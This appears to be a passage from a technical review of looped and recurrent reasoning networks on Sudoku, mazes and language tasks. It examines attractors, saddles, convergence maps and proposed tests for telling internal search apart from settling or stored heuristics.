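On Maze-Hard, a set of 30 by 30 mazes, the same kinds of repeated attempts raised HRM's accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%. But false attractors were rare there, and most failures came from states that kept changing. More attempts can therefore help even when false attractors are not the main cause of failure.

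### Stuck or unfinished?

A run that is wrong after 16 steps may just need more time. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* reports on two versions of TRM run for 512 steps instead of the usual 16, on 1,000 of the hardest puzzles. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other, so more than two-thirds of the apparent failures at step 16 were unfinished computations.

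The runs on the unsolved puzzles had not settled at a false fixed point either, since their latent states were still moving strongly at step 512. These puzzles were no harder than the others by the dataset's ratings.

This seems to conflict with *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, a conference paper on TRM, whose abstract says that failed runs plateau at stable attractors with high error instead of continuing to explore. Part of the conflict may come from what each study measured, since the error can plateau while the state keeps moving. Run length and the choice of puzzles may also matter. For TRM, at least, a constant error over 16 steps is not enough to identify a false attractor.

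### Shaping the basins

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, tried to train networks whose attractors are correct answers. They took a TRM-style network and changed its training in two ways. They drew each starting state at random, so that the network had to reach the solution from many places, and added a little noise at every step to make it less likely to stop early at a wrong answer.

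The first experiment tested how much the loop contributes. A network with 42 separate blocks of layers and no loop solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of the test puzzles, so it had mostly memorised the answers. A network that repeated two blocks 21 times, which takes the same number of layer evaluations, solved 32.6% of the test puzzles with about a twentieth of the parameters. Longer runs and a better training schedule raised this to 84.8%, and the two new changes raised it to 86.4%.

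The best result, 99.8%, comes from 128 random starts of 64 iterations each. This takes thousands of times more computation per puzzle than the network without a loop, which scores 2.6%, so comparing the two overstates the effect of looping. The rise from 2.6% to 32.6% is the fairer comparison.

**When a small residual means a correct answer.** Huang and colleagues use the residual to measure how far a run has converged. Suppose the state is in a basin with a fixed point z\*, and each update shrinks distances within the basin by at least a factor L < 1. Then

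‖z − z\*‖ ≤ ‖F(z, x) − z‖ / (1 − L)

With L = 0.9 and a residual of 0.01, the state is at most 0.1 from the fixed point. If the fixed point decodes to the right answer with some margin, a state this close may decode to it too. But the same bound holds around a false attractor, where a small residual means the network has converged to a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues describe four kinds of landscape, where a landscape is the arrangement of attractors and basins for one puzzle. They illustrate the four kinds by running the network from 512 random states on each of 256 puzzles.

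| Landscape | Do longer runs help? | Do more restarts help? |
|---|---|---|
| No correct attractor | No | No |
| Correct and false attractors | Only once the state is in the correct basin | Yes |
| Correct attractor with a small or weak basin | Sometimes | Yes |
| One broad, stable, correct attractor | Yes | Little |

Longer runs and restarts both improved accuracy, but most of the accuracy was available from a single trajectory. With a single start, going from 16 to 64 iterations raised accuracy from 86.4% to 93.0%, and the 128 restarts then raised it to 99.8%. Restarts did little until each run had at least about four iterations, since a run has to approach an attractor before its answer is worth comparing with others. On a smaller test set, one run of 1,024 iterations solved 96.1% of puzzles, while 128 runs of 64 iterations solved 97.9% with eight times as much computation.

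### Where the search happens

Huang and colleagues call inference in their model "an adaptive search". The abstract of *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* also uses "search", although it describes much the same behaviour that Ren and Liu call guessing. It reports that TRM's trajectories separate within the first few steps and descend into local minima that depend on the starting state. TRM forms a hypothesis early, and later steps mostly stabilise it. Adding noise to the starting state and running more attempts brings an ordinary TRM's accuracy close to the best known results without retraining.

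The disagreement is partly about which system the word "search" applies to. In the essay *The Given and the Found*, lukstafi distinguishes the condition that a correct answer must satisfy, the landscape that training produces, and the path through that landscape at run time. lukstafi also counts restarts as part of the search, which is reasonable for the whole system, since restarts with selection are a search built around the network.

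The parts of this search do not all sit in the same place:

| Method | Candidates | Score | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Answers from separate runs | Agreement between runs | Surrounding procedure |
| Lowest residual | Final states of separate runs | Size of the network's own last updates | Surrounding procedure |
| Guided exploration | Slightly disturbed trajectories | The network's early-stopping output | Surrounding procedure |
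| One long run | Successive states | Possibly whether a state is stable | The network, if anything does |

Selecting the run with the smallest residual is an unusual way to evaluate answers, because it does not involve checking them against the rules of Sudoku. It works only if training has made correct answers more stable than wrong ones. In the original TRM, this method could do worse than a majority vote, because some runs had converged to false attractors. After training with random starts and noise, it did better than a majority vote.

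The early-stopping output is closer to an internal judgement. Huang and colleagues train theirs to predict whether the current answer is correct, so it is a learned score of a candidate. In *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, Corbett, Sood and colleagues use the existing early-stopping output of such networks to give more weight to promising trajectories. Here the network produces both the candidates and their scores, but no run has access to the others, and the surrounding code compares them.

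It is harder to say whether a single run searches. One of the two TRMs that ran for 512 steps reached a correct grid on 875 of the 1,000 puzzles. It kept the solution from then on in 859 of these, and in the other 16 it lost the solution but soon recovered it. Yet it moved off wrong grids, in many cases after dozens of steps. A process that proposes answers, rejects those that break the rules and stops at one that doesn't would behave this way.

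A settling network would too, if only correct grids are stable for a given puzzle. Both descriptions could be true, as they are for the distance numbers in the maze, if wrong grids are unstable because the network detects their conflicts. The probe results in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* are consistent with this, but no experiment described here shows that a detected conflict pushes the state away from a wrong grid. There is therefore strong evidence that the network and its restarts together perform search, but only weak evidence that the network does so alone.

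### Fixed points in looped language models

Looped language models can also approach a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues found that three of their four models did, and that in those three, each layer in the loop has its own fixed point.

Suppose a loop has three layers. Layer 1 turns the state X into Y, layer 2 turns Y into W, and layer 3 turns W back into X. Recording the state only after layer 3 shows a fixed point at X, while recording it after every layer shows a cycle through Y, W and X. The attention patterns in each layer also stop changing from one pass to the next, so the model repeats the same computation in every pass.

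A state could also cycle by changing from one full pass to the next and later returning to an earlier value. Blayney and colleagues searched for these orbits automatically. In Huginn, one of the models that settle, about 0.02% of tokens in a set of mathematics problems failed to reach a fixed point. The figure rose to 0.14% with a long system prompt describing the model's personality. It was 0.05% with meaningless padding of the same length, so length alone does not explain the increase. These numbers depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye, but orbits were rare under every setting they tried.

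Much of this stability comes from the architecture. When Blayney and colleagues tested networks with random weights, most designs approached a fixed point if they added the original input again at each pass, and none did without it. Ouro, the model that kept drifting, does not add the input again, and its method of rescaling activations was unstable even with the input added. Because an untrained network can have a fixed point, finding one in a looped model is not, on its own, evidence that training produced useful attractors.

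The researchers also trained small models in which a single number, ρ, sets how much of the state carries over from one pass to the next. With ρ = 0.25, the model's predictions stayed equally good for many more passes than it was trained on. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse. Stability thus makes it safer to run a model for longer, but these experiments do not show that a model selects between competing answers as it settles. The researchers measured whether the state came to rest, and did not look for several basins for the same input.

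### Solving for the fixed point directly

If the loop only approaches a fixed point, a model could calculate that point by other means. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, built Attractor Models on this idea. An ordinary transformer, the backbone, proposes an initial state y₀. A second network T then defines the final state y\* as the solution of

y\* = T(y\*, y₀)

A numerical solver looks for y\*, using several earlier estimates to take larger steps than plain iteration would. It stops when the residual is small enough. The proposal y₀ enters every step. When the researchers used it only as the starting state, 12.4% of tokens converged within the step limit, compared with 99.7% in the normal design. This agrees with the finding that looped models need a constant input to settle.

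On Sudoku-Extreme, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad tested a variant of the Attractor Model without a backbone, in which each stage starts from the previous stage's result. With 27 million parameters, it solved 91.4% of puzzles, while a TRM of the same size solved none. With 7 million parameters, TRM did better, solving 74.7% compared with 54.3% for the Attractor Model. Aiming directly for a fixed point helped only the larger network in this comparison.

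The language-model results are the most relevant to interpreting settled states. As training went on, the backbone's proposal moved closer to the fixed point, until the solver barely changed it. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this "equilibrium internalization". A model with 140 million parameters and no solver steps did at least as well as a looped model of the same size after eight passes. The final state is still a fixed point, but the network no longer has to settle to reach it. Most of the computation that produces the answer now happens in the backbone, which has no loop and could be using look-ahead, stored heuristics or something else.

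## The path a network's state takes to an answer

Once a looped network reaches a fixed point, further updates leave its state unchanged, so measurements taken there cannot show how it arrived. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves this for several standard tools, including the Jacobian. Its 64 looped transformers all had perfect accuracy on problems like those in training, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0 to 100%. Tools applied to the end of a run could not rank the models. If a network searches, evidence of the search should be in the path its state takes before it reaches the fixed point.

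### Maps of convergence time

Lai and colleagues studied this path by changing only the starting state, while the puzzle and the weights stayed the same. They chose two random directions u and v in the space of latent states and started the network from

z(a, b) = z₀ + a u + b v

for each point (a, b) on a grid, typically 200 by 200. For every start, they recorded the convergence time, which is the number of loops until the decoded answer stops changing. Colouring each point by its convergence time produces a map.

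On hard puzzles, many of these maps are fractal, meaning that magnifying a boundary between fast and slow starting points reveals more boundaries inside it. Fractal maps appeared in several architectures and on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles.

They call the regions of a map "basins", but most of these are not basins of different attractors. Their statistics exclude any map in which fewer than 90% of the starts reached the same final answer or more than 1% ran out of time. The remaining maps show how long different starts take to reach the same answer, and largely leave out the false attractors and unfinished runs found in HRM and TRM.

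To measure how intricate a map is, the researchers divided it into small boxes and calculated the basin entropy of each one:

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of starts in the box with convergence time i. If every start in a box takes 12 loops, S is 0. If half take 12 and half take 30, S is 0.69, and four equally common times give 1.39. The average S over all boxes rose strongly with the average number of loops a puzzle needed, which Lai and colleagues use as a measure of difficulty. Part of this relationship follows from how S is defined, because a puzzle that always takes one or two loops cannot have an entropy above 0.69, while longer runs allow more distinct convergence times.

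They also measured how quickly the uncertainty disappears as two starting points move closer together. The share f(ε) of pairs at distance ε with different convergence times is roughly proportional to ε^α. For a smooth boundary, α is 1, so halving the distance halves the share. With α = 0.2, halving the distance reduces the share by only 13%. The maps of some networks kept the same fractal structure at every scale the researchers examined, while those of others became simpler under magnification.

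### Saddles that decode to failed answers

Lai and colleagues use saddle points to explain the maps. Two starting states on opposite sides of a boundary can reach the same answer, one directly and the other after a long detour past a saddle point.

The two-number system with attractors for "left" and "right" shows how long such a detour can take. Near the saddle, the state's distance from it grows by about 3.7% per step along the unstable direction. Growing from 0.001 to 0.1 therefore takes about 128 steps, and starting from 0.00001 takes twice as long. A tiny change in how closely the state approaches the saddle greatly changes the convergence time, and passing several saddles compounds the effect. This is transient chaos, in which nearby paths separate rapidly for a while but eventually settle.

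When the researchers decoded the slow runs, they found that the states near saddles were failed answers. These were dead ends in mazes and nearly correct grids with repeated digits in Sudoku.

To find the boundaries between routes, they used the fast Lyapunov indicator, which astronomers developed to study the stability of asteroid orbits. At every loop, they compared the decoded state from one start with those from neighbouring starts on the grid, and kept the largest distance during the run. The indicator is low if neighbouring runs take the same route and high if they separate, even if they later reach the same answer.

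Across puzzles, the indicator correlated strongly with how often the decoded answer changed before convergence. Lai and colleagues interpret this as a link between the indicator and the number of different solutions a run visits. However, they counted changes per loop, so a run that alternated between two grids would score highly despite visiting only two candidates. They also computed both quantities from decoded states, and runs whose answers change often have more opportunities to differ from their neighbours. The correlation supports the idea that runs separate where candidate answers change, but it does not show that the network compares those candidates.

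### From wrong attractors to saddles

More direct evidence for saddles comes from a small looped transformer that Lai and colleagues trained to solve eight linear equations with eight unknowns. The arithmetic is modulo 3, so each unknown is 0, 1 or 2 and there are 3⁸ = 6,561 candidate answers.

Early in training, the network had several stable fixed points for each problem, and most decoded to wrong answers. Its state moved smoothly to the nearest one. After about 150,000 training steps, the fixed points for wrong answers became saddles, and runs began to reach the correct answer. The share of correct solutions, the basin entropy and the number of unstable directions in the Jacobian all rose abruptly. The saddles still attracted states weakly, so the maps of convergence time kept the outlines of the old basins.

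When a wrong attractor vanishes in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, it meets an unstable fixed point and both disappear. In the equation solver, the wrong answer instead remains as a saddle that can delay the state.

Before the transition, small disturbances in the equation solver shrank in every direction. Afterwards they grew, but only for the harder unknowns, which can't be found without combining equations. For example, the solver has to subtract x₃ + x₄ = 1 from x₃ + 2x₄ = 0 to get x₄ = 2 (the arithmetic is modulo 3), and then x₃ = 2. The easier unknowns follow by substitution. If x₁ = 2 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, then x₂ = 1, because 2 + 1 = 3, which counts as 0.

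Lai and colleagues conclude that the transition occurs when the network becomes able to reason in several steps. The timing supports this but does not show which steps the network takes. It might try one answer after another, or it might combine equations and have wrong values for some unknowns until it finishes. Decoding the state halfway through would show wrong answers in both cases.

### What changes when the network finishes

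*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* also examines the moment a solution appears in its 512-step runs of TRM. The attention-based version needed more than the usual 16 steps to solve 283 of the 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, with a median of 62 steps. The researchers lined up these runs at the step where each first produced the correct grid.

The state's motion stayed roughly constant, spiked at the solving step and then fell by more than a factor of ten, rather than slowing gradually as the state approached the solution. At the solving step, the median change in the high-level state jumped from 24% to 88% of the state's length. In 99.3% of the late solutions, the high-level state changed more at this step than at any earlier one, even though many earlier steps had also changed the decoded grid.

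This fits poorly with the simplest picture of a state staying near a saddle, because updates close to any fixed point are small and the unsolved runs had large updates throughout. Their states may have been moving around a larger unstable set, as transient chaos allows, or the networks may have been carrying out some other computation that had not finished.

The researchers also measured how the update changes small disturbances. Let d be a disturbance of length 1 in the direction the state is moving. The gain along the path is ‖Jd‖, the length of the disturbance after one step. The largest gain is the greatest value of ‖Jv‖ over all vectors v of length 1.

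| Step | Group | Gain along the path | States with this gain below 1 | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Solved by step 16 | 0.83 | 74% | 25.7 |
| 16 | Solved later | 2.28 | 24% | 392.2 |
| 16 | Never solved | 3.44 | 12% | 529.4 |
| 512 | Solved by step 16 | 0.25 | 96% | 26.8 |
| 512 | Solved later | 0.31 | 92% | 26.9 |
| 512 | Never solved | 2.09 | 30% | 316.9 |

*Gains are medians over 50 puzzles per group, from* *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*.

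On a puzzle that the network solves late, a disturbance of 0.001 along the path typically grows to about 0.0023 in one step at step 16. At step 512, long after the network has solved the puzzle, the same disturbance shrinks to about 0.0003, but one in the worst direction still grows to about 0.027. At every state the researchers tested, solved or unsolved, a disturbance in the worst direction grew.

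A solved state can still be stable despite this growth. Consider a fixed point with the Jacobian

J = [0.3, 27; 0, 0.3]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Both eigenvalues are 0.3, so the fixed point is stable. A disturbance of (0, 1) first grows to (27, 0.3), then shrinks to (16.2, 0.09), and after eight steps its length is below 0.05. Stability depends on what happens over many steps, while the largest gain describes only one.

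The test was to disturb solved states in the worst direction and follow them for 16 steps. In the attention version, the disturbance grew about 24-fold at first but ended at a tenth of its original size. In a version that replaces attention with a simpler way of mixing cells, it grew 6.6-fold and was still 1.9 times its original size at the end. Results for that version varied too much between puzzles to tell whether the disturbance would eventually die out. At unsolved states, disturbances in every tested direction grew until they were about as large as the state itself.

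The solved states of the attention version therefore behave much like attractors, at least over 16 steps. The sensitivity of unsolved states is consistent with transient chaos, but the runs still unsolved at step 512 may or may not have settled later.

### Correct answers without rest

Some networks give correct answers even though their states never stop moving. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, studied two existing maze solvers trained on 9 by 9 mazes. One, DT-Net, solved every larger test maze of the same type, up to 99 by 99, when run for 3,000 steps.

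The researchers then followed DT-Net's state for another 400 steps. In most mazes, it jumped back and forth between two points, so the residual stayed constant, well above zero. If the run had been set to end only when the state stopped changing, it would never have ended. In a few mazes, the state alternated between two loops.

They classified these patterns by their shape. If a small ball is drawn around each recorded state, the balls form one connected piece for a fixed point, two pieces for a two-point cycle, and two pieces with a hole in each for a cycle between two loops. On 100 mazes of the smallest size, the network ended in a two-point cycle on 79 and at a fixed point on 15. At sizes from 39 by 39 to 59 by 59, it ended in a two-point cycle on at least 98 out of 100.

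The other network, PI-Net, reached a fixed point on every maze in this test but made more mistakes on the largest ones. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between the type of final motion and accuracy.

Since an attractor can be a cycle, this motion still counts as settling. The answer stays the same because the readout decodes every state in the cycle to the same route. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) also reports a trained model that gives useful answers after a set number of loops without reaching a fixed point.

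Knutson and colleagues also found some evidence of how DT-Net reaches its answer. On 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes, its output matched that of dead-end filling, an algorithm that closes off dead ends until only the route remains. The matching outputs included mistakes on mazes with loops, which dead-end filling cannot remove. But when the start had several neighbouring squares, DT-Net's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have worked. DT-Net therefore seems to have learned only an approximation of the algorithm.

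Lai and colleagues decoded dead ends from the intermediate answers of different maze solvers. These dead ends could be routes that the networks were trying, or corridors that they had not yet closed off.

### Oscillation near a solution

A state can also oscillate before it settles. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) introduced FPRM, a looped network that stops once its state has almost stopped changing. On some inputs, its state circled in a small region without converging. Suppose each update multiplies a small deviation from the fixed point by −1.1, so that the deviation changes sign and grows. If the network moves only halfway to each new state, the factor becomes ½(1 − 1.1) = −0.05, and the deviation dies out almost immediately. Taking such partial steps is called damping, and it does not change the fixed point.

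Damping raises the question of whether the oscillation was doing anything useful. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* examined states close to correct fixed points. In FPRM, the slowest disturbance changed sign at nearly every step, while in HRM it rotated by about 4 degrees per step. If a disturbance shrinks by a factor r at each step, reducing it a thousandfold takes

ln 1000 / (−ln r)

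steps, which is 66 for r = 0.9 and 342 for r = 0.98. The rest of the state may be able to settle faster, but the oscillation keeps disturbing it.

When the researchers removed the oscillating part once, near the solution, FPRM settled sooner and its decoded answer did not change, so the oscillation at this stage only delayed settling.

The alternating part of the updates seemed to matter earlier in the run. When the researchers began halving it in every update before the decoded answer had stabilised, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 13.1). Removing the same amount of movement in a direction that did not oscillate lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, which could be chance. Halving the alternating part had no effect on accuracy if they began after the answer had stabilised.

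The early oscillation therefore probably contributes to the computation, although the wide interval leaves its importance uncertain. It might move the state between competing answers, but the experiment did not decode what the oscillation represents.

### Are these paths backtracking?

To backtrack, a depth-first search must test whether a branch has failed and record what it has tried. When a network's state passes through wrong answers before reaching a correct one, the process resembles trial and error, but the sequence of answers alone is not enough to establish that the network performs such a test or keeps such a record.

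Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, use "backtracking" more loosely. They gave the looped language model Huginn 260 questions with four possible answers and decoded its preferred answer after each of 30 loops. They counted a case as backtracking if the model preferred one answer for at least three loops, later preferred a different one for at least three, and ended on that second answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm".

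In 72% of the switches, the model abandoned the wrong option that was most similar to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their figures divide the abandoned answers among only three wrong options, so a third is the fairer baseline. The preference is still clear, and it suggests that early loops rely on superficial similarity while later loops rely on something better.

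Two stored associations that take effect at different speeds could produce this switch without the model ever rejecting "fish". Suppose the score for "fish" rises to 1 in the first loop and stays there, while the score for "echinoderm" rises by 0.2 per loop until it reaches 2. "Fish" leads for four loops, and "echinoderm" leads from the sixth. Also, only 52% of the switches led to the correct answer, so a reliable check probably did not cause them.

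Some networks visit answers that are worse than their earlier ones. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) describes an image generator with a looped component that works out how to satisfy a set of rules. A linear probe decoded a candidate answer from each of the component's states. At some stages of generation, the number of broken rules rose above its starting value in up to a fifth of the samples. A local search that accepted only answers with fewer broken rules would never produce this rise, but a settling network could, because the quantity its weights minimise need not match the number of broken rules.

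A Sudoku solver designed by hand shows what an explicit test and record can look like in a moving state. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai (2012), in *The Chaos Within Sudoku*, translated each puzzle into a set of logical conditions. Each condition m has a violation score K_m between 0 and 1 and a weight a_m. The state moves downhill on

V = Σ a_m K_m²

while each weight grows at the rate a_m K_m. If a score stays at 0.5 for 10 units of time, the weight of that condition increases by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Conditions that have been broken for a long time eventually dominate V and push the state away from the failed answer. For puzzles with a solution, the system finds it from almost every starting state.

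Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai found transient chaos and fractal maps in this solver too. Its designers built in evaluation and memory, so leaving a failed answer involves both, but the chaos requires neither. Lai and colleagues expect most trained reasoning networks to resemble a double pendulum with friction, which also moves chaotically for a time and then comes to rest, though it has no candidate answers to evaluate.

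A trained network could keep a similar record in its latent state. It must carry some information forward, because a network without noise that returned to exactly the same state would repeat the same path forever. But that information need not include which answers failed. Two different latent states can decode to the same wrong grid, so the network could return to an answer it had already left.

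If a network copied a standard backtracking program, it should take longer on puzzles where that program backtracks more often. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, the attention model solved puzzles that needed more backtracking slightly earlier, with a correlation of −0.10. Those puzzles all came from a very hard collection, which may hide a broader trend. On a more varied set of 42,023 puzzles, *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* found a correlation of 0.20 for FPRM and 0.37 for a newer network. These networks are probably not running the standard program, but they could be using another kind of search, for which different puzzles are difficult.

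## Tests that could separate search from settling

Search, settling without comparison and stored heuristics can all produce a correct answer, so a useful test is one where they predict different results. We can check such a test on the two-unit competition between a left and a right route, because we know how it works. In the tracing version, an earlier stage sets the starting values, for example 1.0 and 0.9, from the lengths of the two routes. In the wall-checking version, that stage only detects a wall. Both versions then settle through identical updates, but the first searches and the second uses a stored heuristic. A test that misclassifies either version could also misclassify a trained network.

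### Time and starting states

The easiest test is to let a network run for longer before it answers. Extra time can help search, settling and a series of stored rules, but it should not help a single stored rule, so the test rules out only the simplest heuristics. If the readout needs a single active unit, the two-unit competition gives no answer after two updates and answers "left" from the third onward. From a closer start of 1.0 and 0.99, it needs five updates to answer. The wall-checking version would therefore appear to take longer on close decisions, as a search might, although it never examines a route.

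*Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) notes that a latent reasoning model's answer can depend on when the run stops. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy at every step, not just at one chosen stopping point. A search that stores its best plan should not lose a solution it has found.

**Random restarts** vary the starting state and leave the puzzle unchanged. A thorough search should reach the same answer from almost every start, except when options tie. A rule that depends only on the board should also give the same answer. If the network settles without comparing options, the answer should depend on which basin the run starts in, unless one basin covers nearly all the starts. Disagreement between runs is therefore evidence of settling, but it does not rule out local search, which can also stop at different answers. In the two-unit competition, random starting values overwrite everything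 the earlier stage computed. Each route then wins about half the time, so anyone relying on this test would wrongly conclude that the tracing version never compares routes.

**Comparison with a classical solver** tests whether the network takes longer on puzzles where a standard program backtracks more, as it should if it copied the program. The other two accounts do not directly predict this. However, Lai and colleagues point out that such problems tend to be hardest when they are still solvable but have few routes to a solution. These puzzles may slow down many kinds of solver, so a correlation could reflect general difficulty. A better version would use several programs that try options in different orders, and focus on puzzles where their backtracking counts differ. The two-unit competition would fail even this version, because its settling time depends only on the gap between the starting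 values. The tracing version therefore settles slowly when two routes have similar lengths, however many dead ends the maze contains.

### Options that lose

Researchers should be able to decode a rejected option from a network that compares options, but they may also find one in a network that settles. A settling network can pass through wrong answers on its way to the right one, and two stored rules can activate two answers at once. In the two-unit competition, a probe would find the right-hand route at 0.9 in both versions.

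A more informative test would try to decode something that only evaluation requires, such as the length of the losing route or the square where it fails, before the option starts to weaken. The wall-checking version contains no route lengths. The tracing version contains them only in its earlier stage, so a researcher who examined just the two units would miss them.

A related test is whether the network returns to an option it has rejected. A search that records its failures should not return to one, while a settling network keeps no such record and might. But some searches do return, such as iterative deepening, which repeats the whole search with a larger depth limit each time. And many processes never return, but for reasons unrelated to memory. In the two-unit competition, for example, a unit that reaches zero stays there, which could look like a record of rejection.

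Researchers can check whether a network has a record of rejecting an option by reactivating that option. A network with a record should reject it again, probably faster than the first time. In the competition, the left unit ends at 0.2875. If researchers then restore the right unit to 0.9, the right unit wins on the next update, so the competition has no record that the right-hand route lost. The tracing version keeps no record either, so the test would miss a search that discards its scores once it finishes.

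### Editing scores, boards and goals

If researchers find an internal quantity that seems to score each option, they can raise the losing option's score in small steps and note when the choice flips. If the network is searching, the required increase should match the difference in quality between the options, so it should be small when they are nearly equal and large when one is much better. A network that settles without comparing options should also flip its choice once the edit pushes its state across a basin boundary, but the required increase need not follow the options' quality. With a stored heuristic, the choice flips when the edit changes the feature the heuristic depends on.

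Adding slightly more than 0.1 to the right unit at the start of the competition flips the choice in both the wall-checking and tracing versions, so treating one successful edit as evidence of search would misclassify the wall-checking version. Repeating the edit in mazes with different route lengths would separate the two, because the required increase would change only in the tracing version. The effect also depends on timing. Adding 0.2 at the start flips the choice, but adding it after the competition has ended has no lasting effect.

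**Changing the board mid-run** tests how much the network depends on its earlier plan. A rule that reads only the current board, or a search that keeps comparing routes, should reach the same answer as if it had started with the new board. A network that settles without comparing routes may keep a plan that still works but has become worse, and so may a search that stops at the first workable plan.

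A gradual change is more informative. Researchers could lengthen the network's preferred route one square at a time until the network switches to another, then shorten it again. If the network compares current lengths, it should switch back at about the same length. If each route has its own basin, it may not switch back until the original route is much shorter than it was at the first switch. The two-unit competition shows how the simpler test of adding a wall can mislead. If the earlier stage runs only once, a new wall has no effect, so the tracing version looks like a fixed rule. If the earlier stage runs again and resets the units, the wall-checking version responds to the wall and looks like a planner.

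Researchers can also change how the network represents its rules without changing the board. In the Sokoban player, negative activity marks obstacles and erases routes that run into them. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on moments from 512 levels when activity for a planned push fell by more than half in one step, after activity at a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative activity in the short-term channels also serves other purposes, such as competition between directions. The experiment shows not only that the plan changed, but that representing an obstacle often causes the network to drop it.

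**Replacing the goal** tests whether the rest of the network can work with a different one. NicholasKees and janus argue that a general-purpose search must take its target as an input, because a target built into the procedure could not change. Even a network trained for one goal might need this flexibility if it breaks problems into smaller ones with their own targets. A network that searches should produce a complete new plan, including any detours. A network that settles should do the same if the goal is part of its input and training has produced suitable basins. A network that follows a rule such as "move toward the goal" would also pursue the new goal, but would run into dead ends. The most useful goals to test are therefore those the network can reach only by first moving away from them.

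This test classifies both versions of the competition correctly if researchers change the goal in the earlier stage. The tracing version then finds routes to the new exit, while the wall-checking version gives the same answer as before. If researchers look only at the two units, they will find no goal to replace.

### What the tests show so far

Extra computation, a decodable wrong intermediate answer and a choice that flips after one strong edit are weak evidence of search, because a network that settles or applies a stored rule could also show them. Stronger evidence would come from combining tests on the same option. Researchers would decode the point where a losing route fails, edit only that information, and check whether the route's score rises by the expected amount and whether the choice changes when that score overtakes its rival's. A network applying a stored rule that never considers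 the route would not contain this information. A settling network might contain it, but if it didn't compare routes, its choices would not follow the size of the edit from one puzzle to the next. A network that passed all these tests could still be settling, but the settling would be carrying out a search.

| Test | Sokoban player | Chess network | Path-finding transformers | Recurrent puzzle solvers | Language models |
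|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | Passed | Not tried | Not tried | Passed | Not tried |
| Decoding rejected options | Passed | Passed | Mixed | Passed | Mixed |
| Changing an option's score | Mixed | Mixed | Not tried | Not tried | Mixed |
| Changing the board mid-run | Mixed | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |
| Replacing the goal | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Mixed |
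| Random restarts | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Mixed | Not tried |
| Time against a classical solver | Failed | Not tried | Not tried | Mixed | Not tried |
| Returning to rejected options | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried | Not tried |

*"Passed" means the result that search predicts, even if other accounts predict it too. "Not tried" means that none of the studies behind the table ran the test, though others may have. The table covers computation inside the network, not search in written text. For language models, it covers ordinary models without a loop and counts the required rhyme as the goal.*

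All five passes are in the first two rows, where the tests are weak. Some of the gaps are unavoidable because the tests that use extra computation, random restarts or a change of board mid-run only work on a network that repeats a step. Other gaps would be easy to fill. For example, the recurrent puzzle solvers already produce a readable answer at every step, so researchers could count how often each rejected answer returns.

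The Sokoban player has the most complete evidence. Its result for scores is "mixed" because stronger activity wins but only roughly tracks how good a route is. Its one failure is that its thinking time is only weakly related to the work done by A\*. This is evidence against the player running A\* itself, but little evidence for or against other kinds of search.

### Four ways to misread a result

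One mistake is to rely on a probe that reads information the network does not use. Changing the activations helps rule this out but can create other problems. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports cases in which steering a model met the criteria for planning even though the resulting text was nonsense. The edit may have switched off a plan, or it may have pushed the model into states that never occur in normal use. The paper suggests excluding outputs that repeat themselves or to which a language model assigns very low probability. It also has a "can't say" category for unclear cases.

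Researchers can also apply a probe in the wrong place. In the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, many channels are offset from the board, so activity about one square may appear a few squares away. They had to measure each channel's offset before they could read the channel correctly.

Testing only on selected puzzles can make a mechanism look more common than it is. Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of the chess puzzles they started with. This is a sensible way to find look-ahead, and they claim only that the network uses it in certain positions. But the sample cannot be used to estimate how often look-ahead determines a move in ordinary games. It also excludes positions where the network looks ahead and still plays the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues later found such positions by repeating the tests on the network's failures. After developing a test on selected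 puzzles, researchers should run it unchanged on a random sample that includes the network's mistakes.

Researchers can also easily find only the algorithms that people already know. NicholasKees and janus warn that experiments often test a narrower claim than intended, such as whether a network proposes candidates in a form that a linear probe can read. If the network compresses its candidates efficiently, they may have few regularities that distinguish them from noise.

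**Two-dimensional plots** can create the appearance of an attractor. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and researchers often plot a network's states along the first two. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows what this does to a long random walk, which has no attractors at all. After t of n steps, the coordinate along component k is proportional to

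cos(πkt/n)

The first two coordinates trace a smooth parabola. On the plot, the point covers about 2% of the horizontal distance in the first tenth of the walk, 16% in the middle tenth and 2% in the last. It appears to linger in one place, cross to another and stop there, although the real walk never slows down. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, argue more generally that such methods optimise particular statistical properties of the data, which need not match the explanation that looks most natural.

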